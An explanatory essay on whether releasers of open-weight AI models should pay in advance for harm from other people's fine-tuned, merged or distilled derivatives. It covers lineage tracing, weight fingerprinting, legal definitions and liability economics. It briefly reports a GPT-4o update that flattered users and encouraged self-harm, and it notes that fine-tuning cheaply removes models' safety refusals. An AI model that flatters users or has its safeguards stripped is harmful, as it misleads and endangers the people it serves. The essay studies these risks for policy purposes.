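# Charging the Releasers of Open-Weight AI Models for the Risk of Downstream Derivatives

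## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the idea of a charge at release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has put its weights, the numbers it learned in training, on the internet for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Some modified versions, or derivatives, do harm, and their makers are often anonymous or have little money, so victims may go uncompensated. One proposed remedy is to charge the releaser, the organisation that first published the weights, in advance for the harm that other people's derivatives are likely to cause. The idea borrows from charges that governments already place on polluters, mine operators and makers of packaging, and much of the difficulty is determining whether similar charges can work for a file that anyone can copy.

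### Weights, fine-tuning and why a release is permanent

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers that determine what the function does. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous quantities of text, compares each prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is closer. Training is the expensive part of development, and it produces a file of weights. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file.

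An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the standard definition of open-source AI and found that none included the account of its training data that the definition requires. This omission matters to people who want to rebuild a model from scratch, but much less to those who want to modify one, because they can do that with the weights alone.

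The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. It pays a small fraction of the original cost, because the developer has already paid for the general ability. The product is a derivative, and so are merged and compressed models, though a law would need a sharper boundary. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 3 million public models, has counted over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face's summer edition, quoted by Constellation Research, put the count at 151,448, with some 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Derivatives also have derivatives. The third-largest source of them, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth,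 a community account that compresses other people's models and prepares them for fine-tuning.

Most of these are presumably harmless, but the releaser has no control over the ones that are not. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI products. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could take the file off Hugging Face, but copies already downloaded would remain. It could also publish a corrected version, but the fix would work only where downstream developers chose to adopt it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*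 (2026) contrasts this weakness with closed models, whose hosts can update everyone at once. Safeguards are also cheap and easy to remove once the weights are public, which is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open models as a shared international concern.

The releaser has control only when deciding whether to publish, so anyone who wants to influence the outcome through the releaser has to act by then. This is the practical case for a charge due at release instead of a lawsuit afterwards.

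### Open models at the end of 2026

How much is at stake depends on what the open models can do. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models of the day, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but was ahead of the other models it had tested. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July under a permissive, modified MIT licence. Anyone could then download, modify and fine-tune them, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

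Four days before that, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, had published a test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part measured how far a model got towards a working attack on each of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the best closed models managed on about 20 of the 41. The other part was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between 28 and 29. K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten.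 The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone gave it a way in, though the simulated network had no defenders watching.

AISI also estimated how many months open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a few simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models four months older. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI trusts that comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The closed models in that comparison were released in February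 2026 or earlier. Two closed models released in April made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded, and it does not claim that open models will make similar jumps after the same delay.

The gap in general ability is roughly similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open models' scores on 3 December and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. A closed model had reached the score of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier, and that of Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, 177 days earlier. Laboratories may have had such models in private for longer.

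These comparisons matter because a charge should cover marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Anyone who wanted an open model for hacking on 26 July could already download GLM-5.2, so K3 added only the difference in risk between the two. Stronger closed models count for less in this comparison, because their developers can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. Even with these comparisons, nobody has a way to convert percentage points on a benchmark into damages.

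Kimi K3.1 Pro is itself a derivative, which Moonshot made by giving K3 much more training and released with open weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. The company then measured the effect with its own benchmark, which tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws. The released model succeeded on 81% of the tasks, a sister version that had kept the hacking material on 90.5%, and the original K3 on 33.3%. A releaser can therefore lower the risk of its own release, though it gives something up by doing so, and a charge that fell with the risk would reward it. A model's score at release can also badly understate what the same weights can do after further training, which is why testers also try to estimate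 the worst case, although few makers of derivatives have Moonshot's computing power.

### Externalities and corrective charges

The economic idea behind such a charge is about a century old. An externality is a cost or benefit to other people that the person making a decision does not count. Suppose a night flight earns an airline €5,000 and costs the people under the flight path €8,000 in lost sleep. The airline will fly, even though the harm exceeds the gain. A corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, makes the airline pay the €8,000, so the flight would lose money. Now suppose a quieter aircraft would cost €1,000 more to operate and cut the harm, and so the charge, to €2,000. The airline switches aircraft, flies and clears €2,000. The regulator only had to know the cost of the noise, not how aircraft engines work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper on making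 AI more efficient through economic incentives, gives the real example of air traffic charges that pay for noise reduction.

The releaser of a model gains B by publishing it, through reputation, customers and outside improvements to the model. The derivative risk, H, is the expected harm from derivatives that would not have happened without the release. Without a charge, the releaser publishes whenever B is above zero, while a charge equal to H leads it to publish only when B is greater than H.

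Releases also create value for strangers, the externalised benefit, E, which is a larger problem for the charge here than in the case of the night flight. Among the benefits, AISI lists private hosting that sends no data back to the provider, adaptation to particular tasks, a base that no company can withdraw, and safety research that needs access to the weights. Society gains from a release whenever B + E is greater than H, but the releaser facing the charge still compares only B with H. If B is 2 million, E is 9 million and H is 5 million, the release is worth 6 million on balance, but a charge of 5 million stops it. A charge equal to the harm is therefore right only if E is small or somebody pays the releaser for it.

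Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that correction is not the only reason to tax. A tax can also spread costs that fall unevenly, or fund the regulators. Someone could reject the claim that H has a known price and still support a modest charge to pay for testing.

### Why a tax on computing power would not do the job

A proposal that looks simpler is to tax the computation used for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* includes among its options a tax on the number of arithmetic operations each company uses. Counting operations makes sense for limiting energy use, but it is close to useless as a measure of derivative risk. Suppose the original training run takes 10²⁶ operations, a fine-tune takes 10²¹, and the tax is one dollar for every 10¹⁸. The developer would pay 100 million dollars, while someone who fine-tunes the model to write fraudulent emails would pay 1,000 dollars.

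The developer would also owe the same 100 million if it never released the weights. A rate high enough to hurt the fraudster would make the original training run unaffordable, and it would hit the law firm fine-tuning on its contracts just as hard, because the two fine-tunes use the same amount of computation. The tax does catch derivatives like K3.1 Pro, whose further training is itself a large industrial undertaking, but it misses the cheap ones that anonymous people make.

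### Three instruments and the present law

A charge for the release itself could take three forms. A release levy is a non-refundable payment due when the developer publishes the weights. An assurance bond is money or a guarantee that the releaser posts in advance, recovers if no harm occurs and forfeits if it does. Extended producer responsibility, already used for packaging and old electronics, makes producers pay for what happens to their products after sale. Here, releasers would pay to deal with harmful derivatives.

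As of December 2026, no known law or bill imposes any of these on the releasers of open weights, though a clause in a state bill or a fee under another name would be easy to miss. This absence fits the general pattern of AI law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's framework act and California's SB 53, and the duties it lists concern transparency, documentation, copyright, safety and incident reporting. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. Of the taxes that Faivre and Cen survey, the closest is an excise on specific AI activities, a category that would include a release levy.

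### The argument in five premises

There is no statute to examine, so the proposal has to be judged on its reasoning. That reasoning depends on all five of its premises being true.

1. Derivatives cause harm that their makers will not pay for. The harm is real in at least some fields: Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The words about payment matter as much. If victims could find the makers and collect from them, ordinary lawsuits would do and there would be no reason to go upstream. The premise holds where makers are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay or that nobody can find them.

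2. The releaser is the right party to charge. This does not follow from the premise before it. Hosting sites, cloud companies or taxpayers could pay instead. The case for the releaser is that it decides whether the weights come out and in what condition, as Moonshot did when it cut the hacking material. The case against is that a stranger chose to do the harm.

3. The risk can be estimated well enough to price. "Well enough" asks for less than accuracy. A charge that is wrong by a factor of two still pushes releasers in the right direction, whereas one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand is either a token or a ban.

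4. The charge would not destroy more value than it protects. Here the externalised benefit comes in, and with it the question of how many releasers would simply stop publishing.

5. The charge can be collected. Moonshot is in Beijing, and many of the strongest open models come from China. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated in October that, but for two new American releases, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

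The premises also conflict, because a higher estimate of the risk means a larger charge, which gives releasers a stronger reason to publish anonymously or from a country that does not levy it. If only domestic releasers pay, some of them will stop releasing models, their users will lose what those models offered, and people intent on misuse will download a foreign model of similar strength. In that case, failing to collect from foreign or anonymous releasers loses revenue and also undoes the claim that the charge protects more value than it destroys.

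## What counts as a derivative and how it is traced to its source

A charge for derivative risk needs a rule for deciding which later models count as derivatives of a release. No law has such a rule for this purpose, but three texts draw a similar line for other purposes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers take care over what other people did with their models. European Commission guidelines set out when someone who modifies a model takes on legal duties of their own. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill on whom victims can sue. The three texts draw the line in different places, and none of these rules is much use unless somebody can find out which release a harmful model came from. On Hugging Face, that information is missing for most models.

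### Three legal lines

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost above 100 million dollars. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive's unofficial copy of the bill, lists four kinds of "covered model derivative": an unmodified copy, a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with at most 3×10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more computation than that, at a cost above 10 million dollars, became the developer of a new covered model.

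Below that line the original developer was responsible for derivatives as well as for its own model. Before release it had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards that would keep both from causing "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties, at least 500 million dollars of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes by a poorly supervised model, and harms of similar gravity. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Under the bill's negligence standard, a developer that had taken reasonable care would have owed nothing merely because a derivative did damage, whereas a corrective charge would be due however careful the releaser had been.

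The definition was also flawed because, read literally, it counted a small fine-tune as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than 10 million dollars. If 10²⁶ operations cost 100 million dollars, as the bill's own figures suggest, 10 million dollars buys 10²⁵. Only fine-tunes between 10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ operations would have counted as derivatives, and a thousand-dollar fine-tune that strips out a model's safeguards would have been neither a derivative nor a new model. This was almost certainly not intended. The law firm Foley described every fine-tune below 3×10²⁵ operations as a derivative, which is the sensible reading.

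The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another's model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ if it is not.

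The European threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original model. For an original that took 10²⁶ operations, that is 3.3×10²⁵, close to California's threshold. For an original that took 10²⁷, the European threshold rises to 3.3×10²⁶, while California's would have stayed the same until a state agency changed it. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. Both thresholds are far above the computation used in ordinary fine-tuning. A fine-tune of 10²¹ operations would need about 33,000 times as much computation to reach 3.3×10²⁵, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach its threshold.

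When a developer changes its own model after the main training run, the European Commission still counts the result as the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore be the same model as K3 and not a derivative, however much training Moonshot added. This would be a bad rule to copy for a release charge. K3.1 Pro was more than twice as successful as K3 on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, so a second payment would be reasonable.

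The guidelines do not bind providers, and they expressly leave liability law unchanged. A modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes and the data used to make them. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but neither these duties nor the fines compensate victims.

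The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template for state legislatures, treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so that people harmed by a defective model can sue the developer for compensation under ordinary product liability law. The developer stops being the manufacturer if a third party made a "substantial alteration". The change must have materially altered the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model. It must also be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm to justify legal responsibility. Routine fine-tuning does not qualify, and neither does any modification that the developer knew or should have known the release would enable.

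This last exclusion still leaves developers of open-weight models responsible for a great deal. For example, someone might fine-tune an open model until it stops refusing requests for malware. The developer did not want this, and its licence may forbid it. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) already cites at least four papers on how fine-tuning undoes safety training. A developer that publishes weights today would find it hard to argue that it could not have been expected to know of this risk.

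The developer also has to prove that, more likely than not, a substantial alteration occurred and was the proximate cause of the harm (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the developer remains the manufacturer. This is hard to prove when the person who altered the model is anonymous and the altered version exists only on that person's computer. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the model was defective.

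### Three sources of risk

A harmful derivative may draw on ability the base model already had, on the removal of safeguards that kept that ability in check, or on ability someone added later. Williams and colleagues describe the last two as the ways downstream developers raise risk, and note that a developer can do so by accident when a legitimate improvement also turns out to be useful for harm. For example, the hacking skill that Moonshot's K3 had at release is base ability, and what K3.1 Pro gained from further training is added ability. Removing K3's refusals would add no skill but would make its existing skill available to more people.

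| Source of risk | SB 1047 | EU guidelines | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in the base model | Original developer | Original provider | Original developer |
| Safeguards removed | Original developer | Usually no new provider, because removal takes little computation | Original developer, if it should have foreseen the removal |
| Ability added later | Original developer up to 3×10²⁵ operations, then the modifier | No new provider up to one third of the original computation, then the modifier as well | Original developer if the change was routine or foreseeable, otherwise the modifier |

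The European column is the least certain. The Commission's general test is whether systemic risk changed significantly, and removing the safeguards from a very capable model might well change it that much. The person who removed them would then be a provider under the general test but not under the computation test. The computation figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could decide either way.

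The three sources also interact, a problem that no definition can remove. Suppose a model with its safeguards intact causes 1 million euros of expected harm a year. Without safeguards it causes 4 million, with added ability but intact safeguards 2 million, and with both changes 10 million. If the safeguards are removed first, their removal accounts for 3 million and the added ability for 6 million. If the ability is added first, it accounts for 1 million and the removal of the safeguards for 8 million, although the final model is the same. Someone who wanted to charge the releaser for lost safeguards but not for added ability would have to choose a figure from 3 to 8 million more or less arbitrarily.

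The model bill's foreseeability test is probably the most natural of the three lines for a charge due in advance, because an honest estimate made at release already leaves out changes that nobody could foresee. The computation lines bear little relation to harm, but they are easier to check than foreseeability. As Williams and colleagues note, upstream developers are unlikely to be able to predict the risks of every possible modification, so releasers and regulators would argue about what a reasonable developer should have expected.

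### Merges, students, chains and thefts

Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, typically as a weighted average. Suppose Ana merges models from two releasers, and a fraudster uses the result. Under AGORA's text of SB 1047, the merged model would probably be a derivative of both originals if both were covered models, because it is a copy combined with other software, and a related clause treats other models as software. The bill did not count a harm against a model that had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, both releasers would be manufacturers if they meet its definition of a frontier developer. If the merged model was defective and each releaser's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, the victim could collect full damages from either releaser. That releaser could then recover part of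 the money from the other, based on how much each had contributed to the harm.

Merging takes hardly any computation, so Ana would seem to be far below the European one-third threshold. But the European Commission also counts the computation used to train the merged weights toward the new model's total. Merging two independent models of 6×10²⁴ operations each would produce one of 1.2×10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk under the Act, although Ana has trained nothing. The guidelines leave unclear whether the second model's training also counts as part of her "modification" of the first. If it does, she has passed the one-third threshold as well.

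In practice, merging may complicate a charge less than it might seem. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing models, the parents of a merged model are normally fine-tunes of one shared base. In those cases, a charge on the releaser of the base would have only one possible payer.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so it did not count as a derivative under SB 1047, which covered only copies. The Commission leaves the computation used to train the teacher out of the student's total, and counts the computation used to generate the training text only if that text is not publicly accessible. The model bill is broader because it treats a frontier developer as a manufacturer if the harmful model was "derived" from the developer's base model, and it does not define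 "derived". A victim's lawyer would argue that a student derives from its teacher.

If models distilled from another model count as its derivatives, the charge ought to apply to closed models too, since people can train on their outputs, and it is then no longer a charge on releasing weights. If distilled models do not count, people can use distillation to produce a model that is no longer treated as a derivative of the original. Open weights make that easier, because the developer cannot cut off access to a model that runs on someone else's machine.

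Thresholds can fail when several people fine-tune a model in turn. Suppose the original took 10²⁵ operations and five people each add 10²⁴. Each addition is a tenth of the original, so nobody becomes a provider under the one-third rule, even though the additions together amount to half. If the additions were counted together, the fourth person would become a provider after adding only as much as the first. SB 1047 had the same gap. Someone could become a developer under it by fine-tuning a derivative, but it had no explicit rule for adding up several people's work. Under the model bill, the developer would have to prove that some change along the chain was both unforeseeable and the cause of the harm, which gets harder with each change that is missing from the record.

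SB 1047 covered stolen weights, because an unmodified copy was a derivative however somebody had obtained it. The bill excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled, so harm from careless storage could still count. Developers also had to protect the weights against theft and report any theft to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The EU requires providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a systemic-risk model's parameters. The model bill lets a court consider poor protection of the weights when it decides whether a model was defective. A charge due at release does not cover theft, because there has been no release. A company that kept its weights private but guarded them badly would pay nothing until someone brought a liability claim.

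### Family trees on Hugging Face

How much tracing a charge requires depends on when the amount is set. Setting a levy at release requires reasonably good statistics to estimate the harm that derivatives of similar models have done. Making a releaser forfeit a bond after harm requires evidence that a particular model came from a particular release. The obvious place to look for both is Hugging Face, where uploaders can name a model's parent in a field on its page.

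In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these fields to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, and only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own. Some other chains ran to nearly 40 generations. Information was also lost along the chain. A parent's model card, the page that documents a model, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation.

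Licences also differed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded parent-child pairs, with an overall shift from restrictive towards permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, yet when a derivative's licence differed from Gemma's, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't require this. A releaser therefore cannot count on its licence terms reaching people several steps down the chain.

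All of this describes only the relationships that uploaders chose to record. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on storing models more compactly, found that only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 named a model family. The information was missing for 54.3% of the top fifth by downloads and for over 88% of the less downloaded majority. Very few of the undocumented models can be originals with no parent to name, because the same paper counts 99.6% of the models on the site as fine-tuned by 2025. An earlier measurement by Horwitz and colleagues, cited by Bin Adil and Aamir, found no documented parent for over 60% of models. On either figure, the published counts of Qwen derivatives are probably well below the true number if they rest on what uploaders declared.

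Wrong entries are harder to count than blank ones. According to Lan and colleagues, uploaders often copy the information from another repository or edit it in ways that break the true lineage. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes parent entries that are just a generic name or a folder path on somebody's own computer. The same study kept a single parent for each merged model to avoid counting it several times. That is reasonable for statistics, but in a charging scheme it would leave out one of the releasers. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which covers models created up to February 2026, had to combine several fields because no single field had complete links.

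A regulator could make the field compulsory, and honest uploaders would fill it in. But people who make models for fraud or abuse have a strong reason to leave it blank, so the derivatives that matter most for a charge are probably among the worst documented.

### What a fingerprint can prove

Since declarations are unreliable, researchers have looked for evidence in the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Treating the weights of two models as long lists of numbers and comparing their directions gives a score near 1 for closely related models and near 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this with a sample of the weights. It scored a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a French open model, at 0.998 against the original, and an unrelated model of the same shape at 0.003. The tool combines this score with three other kinds of comparison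 and checks the result against 37 known base models.

The scan needs 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes on a laptop. At that speed, a hundred laptops could scan every model on Hugging Face in about 40 days, although the largest models would take longer. The computing required is therefore not much of an obstacle to a public register of model lineage.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 real models whose parentage the publishers had documented. It identified the right parent for all 13 that they scored and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%, and the comparisons were not independent because the same models appeared in many pairs. If only one model in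 a thousand were falsely matched, a scan of the whole site would assign about 2,700 models to the wrong releaser.

A dispute from July 2025 suggests how such evidence would fare in a contested case. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer weight patterns of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, the analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Bin Adil and Aamir's own reports describe a model's weights as, at most, "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's. A strong match might still be enough in a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The tool's exact probabilities would be weak evidence of derivation, though, because its makers fitted them to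 artificial examples and advise caution in interpreting them.

Even a correct match doesn't show which model came first, because the score is the same either way. The order has to come from release dates or other records. A fine-tune of a fine-tune may also match its distant base without showing who made the versions in between. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) addresses this by reconstructing whole chains, but it assumes that no model in the chain is missing and that each has exactly one parent. Private models violate the first assumption, and merged models violate the second.

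Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can sometimes estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. The maker of Monarch-7B had published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool needs a list of candidate parents. When they left the true parent of another model off the list, it assigned a weight of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents. The proportions also don't show how to divide blame, because a parent that contributed 30% of the weights may have contributed all of the harmful skill.

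This method fails on distilled models because a student model shares no weights with its teacher. A releaser can instead plant a fingerprint by training the model before release to respond in a distinctive way. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tests a planted fingerprint that passed to a student even when only a small part of the student's training data overlapped with the fingerprint's subject. Five earlier methods failed in every distillation test. In a broader set of tests, the new method identified all 57 marked versions and misidentified none of the three unmarked models, but three is very few for estimating the false alarm rate. Planting a fingerprint requires the releaser's cooperation, and a releaser that expected to pay for its model's derivatives would have little reason to do it.

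People can also hide a model's origin by adding layers. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had enlarged a 32-layer model to 48 layers without trying to hide its origin. Reordering the weights defeats most direct comparisons. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) proposes a fingerprint based on how a model computes its answers, which held up against reordering, merging and deliberate attacks in tests on several model families. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. It identified the family of most of 76 derivatives but is vulnerable when somebody breaks the model's safety training. That is a particularly serious weakness for a charge on derivative risk, because the typical harmful derivative has lost its refusals.

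Most of these methods also need access to the suspect model, and a victim of fraud has the emails but not the model that wrote them. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care before release that people could attribute the actions of a model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, to the model responsible, "to the extent reasonably possible". Little attribution may be possible when a derivative runs on a stranger's computer.

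## Whether the original releaser is the right party to pay

Charging a releaser makes sense only if the people who modify its model will not pay for the harm they do, and if the releaser is a better choice than anyone else who could pay. Economists have studied both questions for guns, cars and chemical plants. Their results favour charging the producer under certain conditions, and open weights meet only some of them.

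### Modifiers who cannot pay or whom nobody can find

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account, using the example of someone with 30,000 dollars who might cause 100,000 dollars of harm. A court can award the victim the full amount, but the injurer can lose only 30,000, so a liability of 100,000 affects his behaviour no more than one of 30,000. He may take up activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm, and he will be less careful when he does.

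Suppose Ben, who has 30,000 dollars, fine-tunes an open model to give medical advice. Without testing, it has a 10% chance of causing 100,000 dollars of harm. Testing would cost 2,000 dollars and cut the chance to 5%. Ben ought to test, because 2,000 dollars would prevent 5,000 dollars of expected harm. Under strict liability, where he pays whether or not he was careful, testing saves him only 5% of 30,000 dollars, or 1,500, in expected payments, so he skips it. Under negligence, he escapes liability by taking reasonable care. If a court would count the testing as reasonable care, it saves him 10% of 30,000 dollars, or 3,000, so he tests. Ben would test under negligence if he had more than 20,000 dollars, but under strict liability he would need more than 40,000. Shavell proves the general version of this result. Neither rule gives a modifier with no money a reason to test.

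A modifier may also have money but be hard to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used the same terms for this problem and for lack of money, and propose separating the two. The distinction matters for open models. Suppose Ben has a million dollars but works anonymously, and victims would identify him only 2% of the time. He expects to pay 2,000 dollars for every 100,000 of harm. Even under negligence, testing saves him at most 200 dollars, so that rule loses its advantage. A court could multiply damages by fifty to make up for the times he isn't identified, but he would owe 5 million dollars and has only one million.

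Several remedies for defendants who cannot pay also fail when defendants are anonymous. Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements only work on people who come forward, and the threat of prison only works on people who think the police might find them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also points out that asset requirements can keep people with little money out of an activity they ought to be free to pursue. For open models, those people would include students and hobbyists.

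Lawsuits leave a gap when the person who modifies a model is anonymous or poor. The gap is much smaller for a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, or for Moonshot, which made K3.1 Pro out of K3, because both can be found and can pay damages. A charge for all derivative risk would include harm for which victims could already sue somebody, so the case for it depends on the share of harm caused by people lawsuits can't reach.

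### Making the producer pay the shortfall

One remedy Shavell lists is extending liability to somebody connected with the injurer, as when the law makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes. He adds that this reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Many releasers have assets, but they have no control over strangers who download their models.

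*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies when the maker of a dangerous product, such as a gun, should pay for harm its customers do to other people, which is almost the situation here. In the paper's model, one unit injures someone with probability π(x, y), where x is what the maker spends on making that unit safe and y is what the user spends on being careful. An injury costs d, and the user can pay at most w. Makers compete and sell at cost.

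If the user can pay for everything (w is at least d), the user alone should be liable. A user who expects to pay the full bill will be careful, will buy a safer product if the extra safety is worth its price, and will buy no more of it than makes sense. If the user cannot pay for everything, the best form of strict liability makes the user pay w and the maker pay the shortfall, d − w. Hay and Spier call this residual-manufacturer liability. For an injury of 100,000 dollars and a user with 30,000, the maker would owe 70,000. The product's price is then

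p = x + π(x, y) × (d − w)

The user is still too careless, because he has only 30,000 dollars at stake. But the price now includes the harm he will not pay for, so people buy the right amount. Makers also have a reason to improve the design, because they can undercut their rivals by spending a dollar on safety whenever it cuts their expected liability by more than a dollar.

In a footnote, Hay and Spier say that similar results hold if users have plenty of money but are unlikely to be held responsible for the harm. That describes the anonymous fine-tuner well, and this result is probably the best support in economics for charging releasers.

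The result depends on users being alike in how much they can pay and how much harm they tend to do. Hay and Spier give an example in which they differ. A product costs $10 to make. Out of every hundred customers, 99 do no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. Nobody can make the customers pay for harm. If the maker isn't liable either, the price is $10 and everybody buys. Society gains $2.99 from each harmless customer and one cent from the harmful one, or $296.02 in all.

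If the maker is liable, the price has to be 13 dollars because the harm averages 3 dollars per customer. That is one cent more than the harmless customers will pay, so they leave and the price rises to 310 dollars. The harmful customer still buys, and the total gain is one cent.

If residual liability raises the price, its effect depends on which users stop using the product first. It is better than not holding the maker liable if harmful users leave first, but it may be much worse if harmless users do. The worse case seems more likely with language models, because a fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars would accept a higher price than a student who wants to try something out. Hay and Spier also find a problem when makers cannot tell which users could pay for the harm they cause. The users who could pay end up with needlessly safe products, and if most users are of that kind,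 it is better not to hold the maker liable.

A more basic difficulty in applying the model to open weights is that the weights are free. Moonshot cannot add three dollars to the price of K3 for everyone who downloads it, and it cannot charge people who get a copy from somebody else. It has to pay the whole charge out of other income or not publish, in which case harmless users lose K3 along with harmful ones.

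Hay and Spier's model also assumes that safety features stay in the product, so the chance of injury always falls when the maker spends more on safety. With open weights, people who want to do harm can remove those features. If they can easily remove all of them, the releaser's spending on safety has no effect on these people, and a charge can reduce the harm they do only by reducing the number of models released.

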